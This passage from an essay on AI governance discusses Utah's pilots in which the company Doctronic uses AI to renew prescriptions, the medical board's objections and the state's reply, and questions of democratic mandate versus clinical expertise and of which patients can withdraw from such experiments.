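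It isn't always clear which body should decide. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter objecting to a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. The state replied the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that it valued their clinical expertise and would try to address their concerns. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the incidents reported so far ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate" risk. By October, the state had added three more pilots, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

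Utah's elected legislature created the office that arranges these pilots, so the office has a democratic mandate that the board's doctors lack. But the doctors know more about what can go wrong with a prescription, and van de Poel's conditions don't settle what should happen when the office and the doctors disagree.

The right to withdraw also protects some people less than others. An acne patient can delete the app, but a dialysis patient whose hospital relies on the agent would have to find another hospital, and she might not know she was part of an experiment until a delivery failed to arrive.
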